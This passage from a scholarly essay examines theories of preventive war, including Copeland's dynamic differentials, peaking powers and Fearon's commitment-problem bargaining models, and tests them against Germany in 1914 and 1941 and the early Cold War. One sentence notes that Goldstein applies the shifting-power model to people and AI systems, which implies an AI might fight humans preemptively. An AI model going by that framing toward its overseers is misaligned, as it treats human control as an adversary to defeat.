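A rising state also has no reason to wait if it doubts it will keep rising. Brands and Beckley (2021), in *China Is a Declining Power*, accept Copeland's point that a state whose position is steadily improving should put off a showdown. They think the greatest danger comes when a long-rising state faces a sharp decline. Growth has given it a strong army and large ambitions, and has frightened its neighbours into working together. Once growth slows, its leaders may decide to take what they can while they still have the strength.

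Brands and Beckley call these states peaking powers, meaning great powers that grew much faster than the world average and then suffered a severe, prolonged slowdown. Japan is one of their main examples. Its economy grew 6.1 per cent a year between 1904 and 1919 but only 1.8 per cent in the 1920s, and the Depression then closed many of its export markets. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded China in 1937. By 1941 it had a military advantage in the Pacific that American rearmament was about to erase.

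Beckley (2023), in *The Peril of Peaking Powers*, describes peaking powers as the most dangerous kind of country over the past 150 years. *The Dangers of Peak China* (Beckley, 2023) summarises his study of every fast-growing great power in that period that went through a long slowdown. He found that none became milder, and that most repressed dissent at home and expanded abroad. Because he chose the cases by their slowdowns and not by their wars, they can show how often slowdowns end peacefully.

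Beckley measures an outcome much broader than major war, however. He counts as expansion both the United States building a navy and taking territory in the late nineteenth century and Japan responding to its slowdown in the 1970s mainly with trade, investment and diplomacy. He expects stalled powers to use force when foreign markets are closed or supply lines are insecure, and thinks autocracies are especially prone to do so. His cases are better evidence that stalled powers become assertive than that they start major wars.

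Beckley distinguishes peaking powers from both rising and declining ones, because rising powers can wait and declining powers often have to cut their commitments to stay solvent. But his declining powers are already short of resources, whereas Copeland's are still strong and expect to weaken. Brands and Beckley describe Germany in 1914 as having the strongest army in Europe but expecting to be hopelessly overmatched by 1916 or 1917. That is an instance of Copeland's theory, although they call Germany a peaking power. Copeland has since accepted that a rising state may turn to harder policies if it expects to peak soon.

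The two accounts differ on states that are not dominant, such as Japan in 1941. They also differ on slowdowns, since a country whose growth falls from 14 to 6 per cent a year is still gaining on one that grows by 2 per cent. Brands and Beckley use domestic politics to explain part of why such a country might start a war, because leaders who can no longer offer rising living standards may look for success abroad. Copeland's theory deliberately sets such pressures aside. The peaking-power argument therefore extends his reasoning about fear of the future to more states and adds other motives.

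Beckley's argument depends as heavily as Copeland's theory on what leaders believe. China Leadership Monitor's *Organizing American Policy Around “Peak China” is a Bad Bet* objects that China's leaders reject the idea that their best days are over and expect their influence to grow as American dominance fades. If so, they have a reason to wait, regardless of the economic statistics. Beckley's forecast has also become less one-sided. He told Tufts Now (2026) that a world without surging new powers might be less contentious, but it could go either way.

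### What each theory predicts

The Peloponnesian War, fought between Athens and Sparta, shows why the predictions need to be precise. Gilpin describes it as a contest between a rising challenger and a dominant power. But he also writes that the Spartans came to believe time was against them and had only to decide when to fight, which is Copeland's argument. Brands and Beckley claim the same war for their theory, arguing that Athens became more belligerent when it feared losing its naval lead. Gilpin admits that his theory can't predict who will start a war or when, and says historians still disagree about who started this one.

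| Theory | Who starts the war | When | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organski (1958) | A dissatisfied rising challenger | Near equality, before it overtakes the dominant power | Challengers regularly wait until they are stronger |
| Organski and Kugler (1980) | A dissatisfied rising challenger | After it has overtaken the dominant power | Most wars come before the overtaking |
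| Gilpin | Either side | No date, but only once uneven growth has upset the hierarchy | Such wars break out under a stable hierarchy |
| Copeland | A dominant power that expects a deep and inevitable decline | While it is still strong enough to win | Challengers start major wars while expecting to keep rising |
| Brands and Beckley | A fast riser that expects to stall | After growth slows, before its strength fades | Stalled risers usually become more cautious |

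The most useful evidence for choosing between Organski's original theory and Copeland's is what the leaders who chose war wrote and said beforehand about the next ten or twenty years. If they expected their state to keep gaining and attacked anyway, Organski's theory explains the war better. If they thought its position would soon get worse, the case favours Copeland when the state was the dominant military power, and Brands and Beckley when it had risen fast but never led. Timing alone can't separate Organski's theory from Copeland's, because both expect war before the challenger overtakes the dominant power. Knowing who wanted the war helps, but a state that looks like a rising challenger by economic output may have the strongest army and expect to lose its lead.

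## The case that shifting power leads to war only when no agreement can hold

Copeland and Organski disagree about which state starts a major war, but both mainly explain why that state would want to fight. The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that this leaves the main puzzle unsolved. War destroys lives and property, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on the settlement they expect a war to produce. An explanation of war between rational states therefore has to show what prevented that agreement.

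Fearon gives the example of two people who have to divide $100. If they can't agree, they can fight at a cost of $20 each, and each has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, minus $20), so both would prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range. Changing the odds moves the range but doesn't close it. If one person had a 60 per cent chance of winning, the acceptable splits would give that person between $40 and $80. So neither equal power nor a large imbalance can explain a war by itself.

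This argument assumes that the states don't enjoy gambling and can divide whatever they are fighting over. When rivals can't divide it, as with two princes who want the same throne, Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that they could draw lots, with the same odds as a war and none of the damage. However, the loser might refuse to accept the result. Powell compares this to a contract dispute in which arbitration would save both parties money, but only if the loser can't go to court afterwards.

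Fearon thinks rational states miss such deals for two main reasons. One is that states have private information and reasons to hide or misrepresent it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his country a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Russia saw no need to compromise, and Japan couldn't prove its strength without revealing how it planned to win.

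The other reason is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal to war but one cannot assure the other that it will keep the deal later. Fearon explains preventive war this way.

### Why a rising state's promise fails

The following example uses invented figures and a simplified version of Fearon's model. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes the prize in both. War costs each side 0.1 for each period whose prize it decides. The declining state has a 0.7 chance of winning now, so war is worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.2 to it and 2 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4 to the rising state. Together they would get 1.6 from war and 2 from peace.

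Suppose the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 0.2 in the second period. War would then be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to it, so the rising state can demand 0.9 of the second prize and expect the declining state to give in. In the first period, the rising state can offer at most the whole prize, so peace is worth at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 to the declining state. War in the first period is worth 1.2, so the declining state attacks even when offered the whole first prize.

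Both would do better with an agreement that gave the declining state 0.7 of the prize in each period, or 1.4 in total, and the rising state 0.3, or 0.6 in total. But the rising state would have no reason to accept 0.3 in the second period, when it could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting. The declining state knows this, and no court or police force could hold its rival to the promise.

If the declining state's chance of winning falls only to 0.4, the second period is worth 0.3 to it, and peace can give it up to 1.3 in total. War is worth 1.2, so a deal is possible. The rising state could offer slightly more than 0.9 of the first prize, and the declining state would accept. If the chance falls to 0.3, peace is worth at most 1.2, the same as war, and below that no offer is enough.

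In general, the declining state attacks if 2(*p* − *c*) > 1 + (*q* − *c*), where *p* is its chance of winning now, *q* is its chance later and *c* is the cost of war per period. If *q* is smaller than *c*, the right-hand side is 1, because the rising state can take the whole second prize without a fight. The table changes one feature of the example at a time.

| Version of the example | The declining state attacks if its later chance is below |
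|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.3 |
| The declining state sets the terms in the second period | 0.1 |
| War costs each side 0.2 per period | It never attacks |
| The declining state's chance now is 0.9 | 0.7 |
| The declining state's chance now is 0.6 | It never attacks |

The second row matters because Fearon and Powell make different assumptions about who sets the terms. In Fearon's model the rising state makes the demands, while in Powell's the declining state makes the offers and has to concede only what its rival could get by fighting. Peace is therefore worth more to the declining state in Powell's model, and war requires a larger shift in power.

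According to Fearon, a declining state in this model fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, and it need not fear an attack. He cites the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to gain considerable leverage over the US economy, which depended on oil.

Fearon adds that the declining state has a commitment problem too. If it could commit to fighting in the second period rather than giving in to larger demands, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would not need to fight in the first period. But by then, giving in is better than a war it will probably lose, so the threat isn't believable.

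### How large and how fast the shift has to be

Powell extends the argument to any number of periods. Each side can secure a minimum by fighting, and peace creates a surplus because it avoids the damage of war. War breaks out if the rising state's minimum is about to grow, from one period to the next, by more than that surplus. Suppose two states expect to deal with each other indefinitely and value the future almost as much as the present, and war would destroy a share *d* of the prize. Then the declining state fights if its chance of winning is about to drop by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). The drop must exceed about 11 percentage points if war would destroy a tenth of the prize, and about 43 points if it would destroy three tenths.

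The speed of the shift matters because the states can make a new bargain in each period. By Powell's condition, a fall from 0.7 to 0.2 in one step would lead to war at either level of destruction. The same fall in ten steps of 0.05 would not, because at each step the declining state would lose less by conceding a little than by fighting. A state could therefore decline a long way without a war if it declined gradually.

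Bargaining can also shift power, because a state that gives up territory may have fewer resources to defend what is left. One concession could then lead to another. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models two states in this position. If small transfers of land change the military odds only slightly, the state making the demands can always find a transfer small enough for the other to accept, and the two never fight. The concessions usually stop at a rough balance where land adds little to military strength, but where it adds a lot, the weaker state may give up all or nearly all of its land without a war.

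War becomes possible when a small transfer causes a large jump in the balance of power, for instance by giving one side control of a mountain pass. In Fearon's model, any such jump can cause a war if the states are patient enough. Powell shows that this result depends on treating the losses from war as a fixed amount, which becomes trivial compared with a long future. If war instead destroys a constant share of the prize, the jump has to be fairly large. For example, if war destroys a tenth of the prize, the jump must be at least about 11 percentage points.

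Powell also applies his condition to preemptive war. A state that negotiates instead of striking first gives its opponent the chance to strike first. If surprise is a large advantage, continuing to negotiate causes a sudden shift in power. As in preventive war, a state may fight because it can't rely on the other side to hold back.

It is less clear how often economic growth produces shifts this large. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large, rapid economic shifts exceedingly rare. Economies usually grow by a few per cent a year, which gives governments many chances to renegotiate.

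### Shifts that a state brings about deliberately

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments. A state can choose whether to build a new weapon, so the threat of preventive war may deter it. They find that peace prevails when the state's rivals can see its decision perfectly. If they can't, the state may be tempted to build in secret and present them with a finished weapon. Knowing this, its rivals may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

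A variation on the two-period example shows why a rival might be tempted to arm in secret. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning will stay at 0.7 unless its rival builds up its forces, which would lower it to 0.2. If the rival doesn't build, it can keep 0.4 of the prize in each period, for a total of 0.8. If it builds openly, the declining state attacks and the rival gets 0.4. If it builds in secret and the declining state suspects nothing, the rival keeps 0.4 and then 0.9, for a total of 1.3. The rival gains from arming only if the declining state doesn't notice, so a suspicious government can't take a lack of visible activity as proof that its rival isn't arming.

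This can lead to wars against states that aren't arming. Levy notes that American leaders used fears of an Iraqi nuclear capability as a main justification for the 2003 invasion. Inspectors later found no active nuclear weapons programme.

A declining state may therefore attack even when it has all the facts if its rival is bound to grow stronger. But if the rival can choose whether to grow stronger, better inspection may be enough to keep the peace.

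Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state wouldn't limit its own growth. In the two-period example, it could give up enough weapons to keep the declining state's later chance at 0.3. It would then give away the first prize and keep 0.8 of the second, twice the 0.4 it could expect from a war. Such a limit doesn't depend on trust in the way a promise about future demands does, because the rising state would no longer have the power to back up those demands.

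Chadefaux proves that in a model with two fully informed states, shifts in power never cause war if the states can bargain over the sources of power as well as whatever is in dispute. The result holds however large or fast the shift would have been. His real examples of such bargains include the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range nuclear forces, and India and Pakistan's withdrawal of troops from their border in 2002 after they came close to war.

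Chadefaux notes that such bargains can fail because of third parties, domestic politics or the difficulty of exchanging one source of power for another. For example, a state that disarms to reassure one neighbour may leave itself exposed to a second. His basic model also assumes that what a state gives up is useful only for fighting. This is roughly true of missiles but not of steelworks or engineers, which add to a country's wealth as well as its military strength.

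### Levy's propositions about dangerous shifts

Levy draws on historical cases as well as formal models. He expects the incentive for preventive war to grow with the size of the shift, so that a complete overtaking is more dangerous than a partial catch-up. He also expects permanent shifts to be more dangerous than temporary ones and thinks the speed of the shift may matter. These expectations fit the bargaining models, although permanence matters in those models only because a lasting loss of leverage does more harm than a brief one.

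The usual measures of power, such as population, output and the number of soldiers, can miss sudden jumps. Levy's examples include Egypt's purchase of Czech arms in 1955, which threatened to change the military balance with Israel far faster than differences in economic growth could, and Russia's completion of its railway to the Far East. Statistical studies that find little connection between shifting power and war may therefore have measured the wrong shifts.

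Levy adds that a state is more likely to attack if it has a good chance of winning with acceptable losses, expects its rival to take advantage of becoming stronger and has few other ways to protect itself. After the Czech arms deal, Israeli leaders believed that another war with Egypt was inevitable, and they failed to get weapons from France or the United States. Both made an early attack more attractive. Even under these conditions, a preventive war is a gamble, and Levy quotes Bismarck's remark that it is "like suicide for fear of death".

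A state that is very likely to win may also have no reason to start a preventive war. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, notes that a state with an enormous lead over a weak but growing opponent faces no immediate threat to its position, so it can wait to see how far the opponent rises.

Levy does not think the preventive motive alone explains Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956, or other wars. It may have been necessary, but so were other conditions. Fearon similarly concludes that in 1914 fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to risk a general war but probably didn't cause it alone. He suggests that preventive fears usually combine with other causes, such as private information. The war of 1904 seems to fit, since preventive fears and private information were both present.

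The models also assume that both sides agree on who is rising, but real governments may disagree. Levy suggests that in 1870 France feared Prussia's growing power while Prussia worried about French army reforms. Each may have thought it had reason to fight soon. A model with one declining state and one rising state, both fully informed, can't represent this.

### Agreement and disagreement with Copeland

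Fearon and Powell agree with Copeland that a state may start a war because it expects to lose power, even if neither side wants conquest for its own sake. Monteiro and Debs cite all three for the argument that large, rapid shifts in power can lead powerful states to fight preventive wars. The theories differ on how strong the declining state has to be, what it fears and which kinds of decline are dangerous.

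Unlike Copeland's theory, the bargaining view doesn't require the declining state to be dominant. In the two-period example, the declining state needed more than a 0.6 chance of winning, but only because the rising state could compensate it with the first prize, which was half of everything at stake. In a long relationship, a single period's prize is a much smaller share of the total. Suppose a weak state's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.3 to 0.15, and war would destroy a tenth of the prize. Fighting now is worth 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 per period. If the weak state waits, its rival can later claim 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765, leaving it with 0.235. The weak state will therefore attack if both states are patient enough.

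Levy agrees that any declining state can act preventively, although he thinks this may be more common for the leading one. This view explains Japan's attack in 1941 more easily than Copeland's theory does. But Levy treats Japan as an exception, because weaker states usually have too little chance of winning. Superiority may therefore be common among states that start preventive wars, but not required. The model applies to any two parties whose relative power is shifting, so Goldstein can also use it for people and AI systems.

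The two views also differ on intentions. Copeland's declining state fears that its rival may become aggressive. In Fearon's model, the states fully understand each other's aims, which never change, but the rising state will still demand more once it is strong enough to get it. Evidence of friendly intentions would therefore reassure Copeland's declining state but do little for Fearon's, which needs a limit on its rival's power or some way to enforce the agreement.

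Fearon also asks why a declining state should expect a later attack, since war would still harm its rival and the two could still make a deal. Copeland can reply that his states also fear threats and forced concessions, and that a state seeking security would not accept the gradual extinction that Fearon's 1996 model allows. They then disagree about how bad the later peace would be. A war that might destroy the state would be hard to justify if peace meant losing some trade or territory. If peace threatened the state's survival, the two theories would differ little.

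Another difficulty, raised by Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), is that existing versions of the theory don't explain how fighting removes a commitment problem unless it eliminates one side. After a limited war, the rising state might start growing again. The objection matters less for the wars Copeland studies, which can eliminate a great power.

Copeland and the bargaining view disagree most about slow decline. Copeland worries most about stagnation and an inferior economic base, which usually develop over decades. The bargaining view expects states to manage such gradual change through small concessions. Copeland's position is strongest when gradual economic growth leads to a sudden military jump, such as the completion of a large arms programme. His position is also stronger because a state can't easily bargain away its population or education system.

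Diplomatic records can help test these claims. If a rising state offered real limits on its power and the declining state attacked anyway, that would seriously weaken the bargaining explanation. The absence of an offer is less informative, because a commitment problem may not show up in the negotiations. Fearon thinks, for example, that a Russian promise in 1914 to restrain itself in the Balkans would have been too "obviously unenforceable" to be worth proposing.

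## The two world wars and the Cold War as tests of the theory

Germany in 1914 is Copeland's most important case, and historians have argued about it for over a century. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), the historian Marc Trachtenberg reviews newer research that spreads responsibility for the war among several powers. Copeland and the historian Stephen Schuker reply that Germany alone wanted it.

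Historians mostly agree on the order of events that led to the First World War. On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and a week later German leaders promised Austria-Hungary their support against Serbia. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Russia, Serbia's protector, ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, and Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France two days later. Britain joined on 4 August, after German troops entered Belgium.

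### What German leaders feared in 1914

Copeland stresses that Russia had three times Germany's population and forty times its land. French loans were also helping Russia enlarge its army and build railways towards the German border, and both sides expected this work to finish around 1917.

The date mattered because of Germany's war plan. The Schlieffen Plan sent most of the German army west to defeat France first and left the eastern border thinly defended. This could work only while Russia needed weeks to assemble its forces. Faster railways would eventually let Russia assemble them too quickly for the plan to work, so a slow change in economic strength was about to weaken Germany's military position fairly suddenly.

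Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, said in 1914 that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies but that in two or three years it wouldn't know how to cope with them. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg later admitted that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". Trachtenberg accepts that this reasoning shaped German policy. A few historians, including Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte, don't think it influenced Bethmann.

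### Whether Germany wanted a continental war

Copeland argues that from late June 1914 Germany's civilian leaders preferred a continental war to any peaceful outcome, as long as Austria fought beside them and Russia took the blame. In his reply to Trachtenberg, he sets this out as a ranking of possible outcomes. He also attributes a ranking to Trachtenberg, but it is Copeland's own reconstruction.

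| Whose preferences | From most to least preferred |
|---|---|
| Germany, according to Copeland | Continental war with allies; local war in the Balkans; negotiated peace; status quo; continental war without allies |
| Germany, on Trachtenberg's account | Local war in the Balkans; negotiated peace; status quo; continental war with allies; continental war without allies |
| France, according to Copeland | Status quo; negotiated peace; continental war with allies; continental war without allies |

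In Trachtenberg's account, Germany risked general war to win something smaller and would have been relieved if Russia had backed down, whereas in Copeland's account it would have been disappointed.

Copeland's first piece of evidence is a comparison of July 1914 with the winter of 1912–13, when Austria and Russia kept forces ready on their common border during the First Balkan War. Germany held Austria back. In February 1913 Bethmann warned the Austrian foreign minister that Russia could hardly stand aside if Austria attacked Serbia, and that forcing the issue just then would be a grave mistake. Moltke told his Austrian counterpart that a European war was inevitable, but that the Slavs had to be the aggressors. Copeland infers that Germany was waiting until it had completed its army programme and enlarged the Kiel Canal, which its navy needed, and that it was ready by July 1914.

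The comparison is useful because Bethmann knew in 1913 that Russia might intervene, and he had no obvious reason to think that risk had gone by 1914. But military readiness wasn't the only change between 1912 and 1914, since the Austrian heir had been assassinated. Trachtenberg also notes that Bethmann was trying to restrain Austria when he wrote the 1913 letter. That gave him a reason to make Russian intervention sound certain.

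Copeland also relies on the diary of Bethmann's secretary, Kurt Riezler. Early in July, Riezler recorded the chancellor's gloom about Russia, "which grows and grows", and his expectation that a great war would overturn everything that existed. Two days later Bethmann said that if war came "from the East", Germany could hope to win it, and that if the Tsar or the French prevented war, Germany would still have a chance of splitting the alliance against it. Copeland takes "still" to mean that the diplomatic success was second best. One word is weak support for that reading, since Bethmann could equally have been listing two acceptable results without saying which he preferred.

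The German declaration of war on 1 August is harder for Trachtenberg to explain. Germany didn't expect to fight Russia seriously for weeks, so it had no military reason to declare war at once. It had sent Russia a twelve-hour ultimatum that threatened only mobilisation, and Bethmann hid the planned declaration from every senior officer except Moltke. Copeland concludes that Bethmann wanted to stop Austria and Russia from making a last-minute deal. Bethmann told his angry generals that international law required a declaration before an attack, which Copeland finds absurd because German troops marched into neutral Belgium three days later. Even so, declaring war first made Germany look like the aggressor, which is odd for a government that had spent July trying to blame Russia.

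Two reported remarks support the same conclusion as the declaration. On 31 July a German official supposedly admitted that his government's only fear was that Russia would give in. The British ambassador in St Petersburg heard of this through a neutral diplomat and published it years later. On 1 August, when the Kaiser wanted to halt the advance in the west because of a false report that France would stay neutral, Moltke complained that all they needed now was for Russia to back off too. He may have been sarcastic, and since everyone agrees that he had been urging war for years, his remark is weak evidence of what Bethmann wanted, which is the point in dispute.

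### Evidence for a smaller war

Much of the older case for German guilt comes from the historian Fritz Fischer, who argued in the 1960s that Germany had planned the First World War. Trachtenberg checked several of Fischer's documents and found that they didn't support his claims. For example, Fischer wrote that after the Kaiser met his military chiefs in December 1912, Bethmann wanted to prepare the public for a great war. But in the memorandum Fischer cites, Bethmann insists that the public learn nothing of the military preparations and forbids any press campaign about them. Trachtenberg notes that Copeland's book repeats some of Fischer's claims about this episode as fact. Schuker thinks Trachtenberg greatly exaggerates the faults and that most of Fischer's readings are still convincing.

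In one of the disputed documents, Gottlieb von Jagow, who ran the German foreign office, wrote to the ambassador in London on 18 July 1914 that Russia wasn't ready to fight but would be in a few years. He concluded that Russia would want to avoid war for now, so Austria might be able to punish Serbia without a wider conflict. German leaders had reached a similar view on 5 July, provided Austria moved fast. Fischer instead presented Jagow's assessment of Russia's readiness as an argument for attacking Russia immediately.

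Jagow reasoned about Russia much as Copeland does about rising states. A German leader who agreed with Jagow could have backed Austria expecting only a small war. Evidence that Germans feared Russia's strength by 1917 therefore fits both accounts, and can't show by itself that they wanted a continental war in 1914.

By the end of July 1914 some German leaders seemed shaken. Bethmann told Prussian ministers on 30 July that governments had lost control and "the stone had started rolling". Moltke had just predicted that the war would destroy European civilisation for decades. Copeland doesn't see this as a problem for his theory, since leaders may dread a war they regard as the lesser evil. He has a point, but it also means that we can't tell whether they chose war deliberately from either Moltke's despair or the beaming faces one officer saw at the war ministry.

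### Domestic politics, honour and Austria

Fischer also argued that Germany's ruling classes hoped a war would ease social conflict at home. Few historians still believe this. In June 1914 Bethmann said that a world war would greatly strengthen the Social Democrats and might topple some thrones. The French historian Raymond Poidevin searched the German archives and found no document in which business leaders called for war. Trachtenberg and Copeland both reject Fischer's argument. Its rejection helps Copeland's case because his theory requires security to be the main motive.

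Germany was spending about 3.5 per cent of its national income on defence just before the First World War. The historian Niall Ferguson argues that it could and should have spent more, but that its political institutions made this very difficult. If he is right, Germany's decline was not entirely inevitable in Copeland's sense. Higher taxes and a larger army might have held off the danger for some years, though Russia would still have had a larger population. Copeland assumes that leaders act free of domestic pressure, so he has trouble explaining why they would find it easier to start a continental war than to raise taxes.

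Germany's superiority is also in doubt. Copeland's theory requires a marked military lead in a multipolar system, and he describes German power as at its peak in July 1914. But in May, Moltke had told the Austrian chief of staff, "We do not have superiority over the French." Some of his planners thought the army couldn't achieve the quick encirclement of France on which the war plan depended. Germany may well have been the strongest single power, but its leaders seem to have acted because their chances were getting worse, without much confidence that those chances had ever been good.

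Schuker accepts Copeland's view of who wanted war but rejects his explanation. He calls the German fear of Russia a "paranoid fantasy", fed by a belief in inevitable struggle between races. German leaders had no intelligence that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. Two prominent businessmen, Max Warburg and Albert Ballin, told the Kaiser that Germany was growing stronger every year and could wait. Robert Jervis, the political scientist who introduces the forum, thinks the fear was reasonable. Copeland's theory requires that leaders believed in the decline, whether or not it was real, and assumes that they used their information rationally. If Schuker is right, the case still shows that expected decline can cause a war, but it doesn't show whether a calmer government with the same neighbours would have fought.

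Honour provides another motive. In November 1912 Bethmann promised to avoid war for as long as he could "with honour", and said Germany couldn't let its ally be humiliated. Honour also helps explain why Russia wouldn't abandon Serbia. It explains the timing of the war less well, since German honour was just as much at stake in 1913, when Germany told Austria-Hungary to hold back.

Williamson (2014) describes in *July 1914 revisited and revised* how the belief that Germany was fully responsible for the war has begun to erode. Newer accounts give more attention to Serbia, Austria-Hungary and the alliance between France and Russia. Austria is a difficult case for Copeland because it was the first great power to go to war and was plainly in decline, but was one of the weaker great powers. Copeland answers that Austria wanted only a quick local war, and that German leaders worried throughout July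 that it would back down. So even in his account, two declining powers wanted a war, and Austria's local quarrel gave Germany, the stronger of the two, its chance.

### Whether every power favoured 1914

Copeland's theory predicts that rising states will try to buy time. Trachtenberg objects that French and Russian leaders also talked as though war now would be better than war later. In 1913 General Édouard de Castelnau, the second most senior officer in the French army, favoured an early war, and on 30 July 1914 he said that France would never have a better occasion. President Raymond Poincaré wrote on 6 August that American mediation would be the worst thing that could happen, because it would leave Germany as strong as ever.

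The Russian evidence is weaker. The war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, reportedly said in late 1912 that Russia would profit from starting the war as soon as possible. But during the July crisis he privately made sure the foreign minister knew how weak the army was. Trachtenberg himself doubts that Sukhomlinov meant what he said, and treats the war minister's public toughness as a sign of the political mood.

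*Better Now Than Later* (Snyder 2014) argues that all the continental great powers saw 1914 as a favourable moment for war. Political scientists find this puzzling because relative power can't move against everyone at once. If waiting makes Germany weaker compared with Russia, it makes Russia stronger compared with Germany, so one of them should want to delay. Snyder argues that the paradox shows the limits of the bargaining theory of war. According to SIWPS's *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I*, he explains it by worries about allies and by domestic politics. Good Authority adds that every continental power planned to open with an attack, although each would have done better on the defensive. Those plans encouraged the idea that a preventive war could make a country safe.

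The worry about allies is clear in the documents. A war over Serbia guaranteed that Russia would fight on France's side, while a later quarrel over somewhere like Morocco might not. Bethmann made almost the same point about Austria to Riezler, saying he preferred a war that Germany joined for Austria's sake to one that Austria would have to join for Germany's. Each side could therefore think its coalition was at its most reliable, even though Russia's growth favoured only one of them.

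Copeland replies that Trachtenberg confuses wanting to fight beside allies in a war that seems unavoidable with a preventive motive, which means choosing war when peace is possible. Most of the French statements date from late July, when peace was already becoming less likely. At the end of the month France pulled its troops ten kilometres back from the border, which Copeland takes as a signal that it did not want to provoke Germany. France also had strong reason to wait until Russia had finished its railways, and Castelnau privately thought France would be technically better prepared in another year.

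This reply works well for July 1914 but less well for 1912 and 1913, when Castelnau was already telling a Russian attaché that he would like a war. Copeland concedes that French diplomats sometimes sounded in 1912 as if they wanted Russia to start a war in the Balkans, but he argues that by June 1914 the great majority of key French decision-makers wanted at least a couple more years of peace. Schuker adds that soldiers had little political power in France. Poincaré's note of 6 August is weak evidence for either side because the fighting had begun by then.

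Levy disputed Snyder's account in their exchange, *Everyone’s Favorite Year for War—or Not?* (Snyder and Levy 2015). In a later article with the historian William Mulligan, he argued that most Russian leaders hoped to avoid a confrontation but feared that if they abandoned Serbia, Russia would lose credibility and a position in the Balkans that even the finished military reforms couldn't restore. If so, Russia was a rising power that no longer thought it safe to wait, because one part of its position seemed about to collapse. It didn't regard 1914 as a good year for war. This account fits Copeland's theory better than Snyder's paradox does, but it also shows that a state can be rising overall and still refuse to buy time.

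### Germany and the Soviet Union, 1939–41

Copeland explains the Second World War much as he does the First. Germany again had the strongest army in Europe but much less land and a much smaller population than Russia, which Stalin was rapidly industrialising. Copeland argues that Hitler and his generals feared what the Soviet Union would become. They had to defeat Poland and France first to avoid fighting on two fronts.

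Hitler's statements are good evidence that he thought about timing in these terms. In August 1936 he pointed to the growth of the Red Army and ordered that Germany be ready for war within four years. In November 1937 he told his commanders that Germany must act by 1943–45 at the latest, because after that its weapons would be ageing and its rivals would have caught up.

But a reason for attacking soon isn't necessarily the reason for attacking at all. Hitler had demanded land in the east in *Mein Kampf* in the mid-1920s, before Stalin's first five-year plan, and he described Russia then as ripe for collapse. That is hard to read as fear of a rising power. In January 1941 he told his generals that since Russia had to be beaten in any case, it was better to do it while its army was badly led and badly armed. His argument about timing is preventive, but it takes the war itself for granted. Copeland's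 theory has to explain why he wanted the war, because it assumes that states want only security.

Copeland's best answer is that many senior officers supported the war for strategic reasons without sharing all of Hitler's racial beliefs. General Ludwig Beck, the army's chief of staff, resigned in 1938 because he thought Germany would lose a war against Britain and France, and his quarrel with Hitler was largely about risk and timing. However, the generals aren't an independent sample, because those who kept their posts had been selected partly on political grounds. The war minister and the commander of the army both objected at the 1937 meeting, and both had lost their posts by the following February. Fordham raised a similar problem about Japan's leaders.

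The continuity between the two wars does little to decide between Copeland's explanation and an ideological one, because both predict that German leaders would focus on the east each time. Copeland sees the same fear of Russia in 1914 and 1941, as one would expect from Germany's geography. Schuker, in the forum with Jervis and colleagues, says that Social Darwinist ideas about Germany's place in the world also carried over from one war to the next.

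Better evidence would come from situations in which security and ideology would have led to different choices. A weaker or stagnant Soviet Union should have made war less attractive to Hitler if security drove German policy, and more attractive if ideology did. If security was the motive, real limits on Soviet power might also have satisfied him. Hitler's writings from the 1920s support the ideological explanation, as do the German plans to starve millions of Soviet civilians and settle Germans on their land, which went far beyond what defeating a future military rival required. Documents showing that the generals had pressed for war against the Soviet Union before Hitler did, because of Soviet growth, would support Copeland. The most defensible position is that expected decline helps explain when Germany attacked but explains much less about why.

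### The early Cold War

The theory also has to explain why some declining powers don't start wars. After 1945 the United States faced a single rival, so on Copeland's view it didn't need a large lead to consider attacking. For four years it alone had atomic bombs, and it knew this monopoly wouldn't last. It instead chose containment, a policy of limiting Soviet power through alliances, economic aid and military bases.

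According to Copeland, American leaders began to contain the Soviet Union in mid-1945, before they had decided that Stalin was hostile. They worried about what it might become if it could draw on the resources of Europe and Asia. But the United States was still far ahead in economic and potential power, and even in 1950 Soviet output was only about a third of American output. Containment could therefore protect the American lead at much less risk than a war, and in Copeland's terms the expected decline was neither deep nor inevitable. He also thinks containment made Stalin more suspicious and helped start the Cold War.

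American officials discussed preventive war. NSC-68, a secret policy paper written in April 1950 after the first Soviet atomic test, warned that the danger would be greatest around 1954, when the Soviet Union might have enough bombs for a devastating surprise attack. NSC-68 rejected attacking first because an atomic strike probably wouldn't force a surrender, Soviet armies could still overrun much of Europe, and many Americans would find such a war morally repugnant.

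The first two reasons fit Copeland's cost-benefit reasoning, but the third isn't part of his theory. The United States also had only about fifty atomic bombs in mid-1948, so it may have been unable to win without unacceptable losses. Any of these reasons would have produced the same restraint, so it is hard to tell from this case which mattered most. The case does count against a cruder version of the theory in which any dominant power that expects to lose ground will attack.

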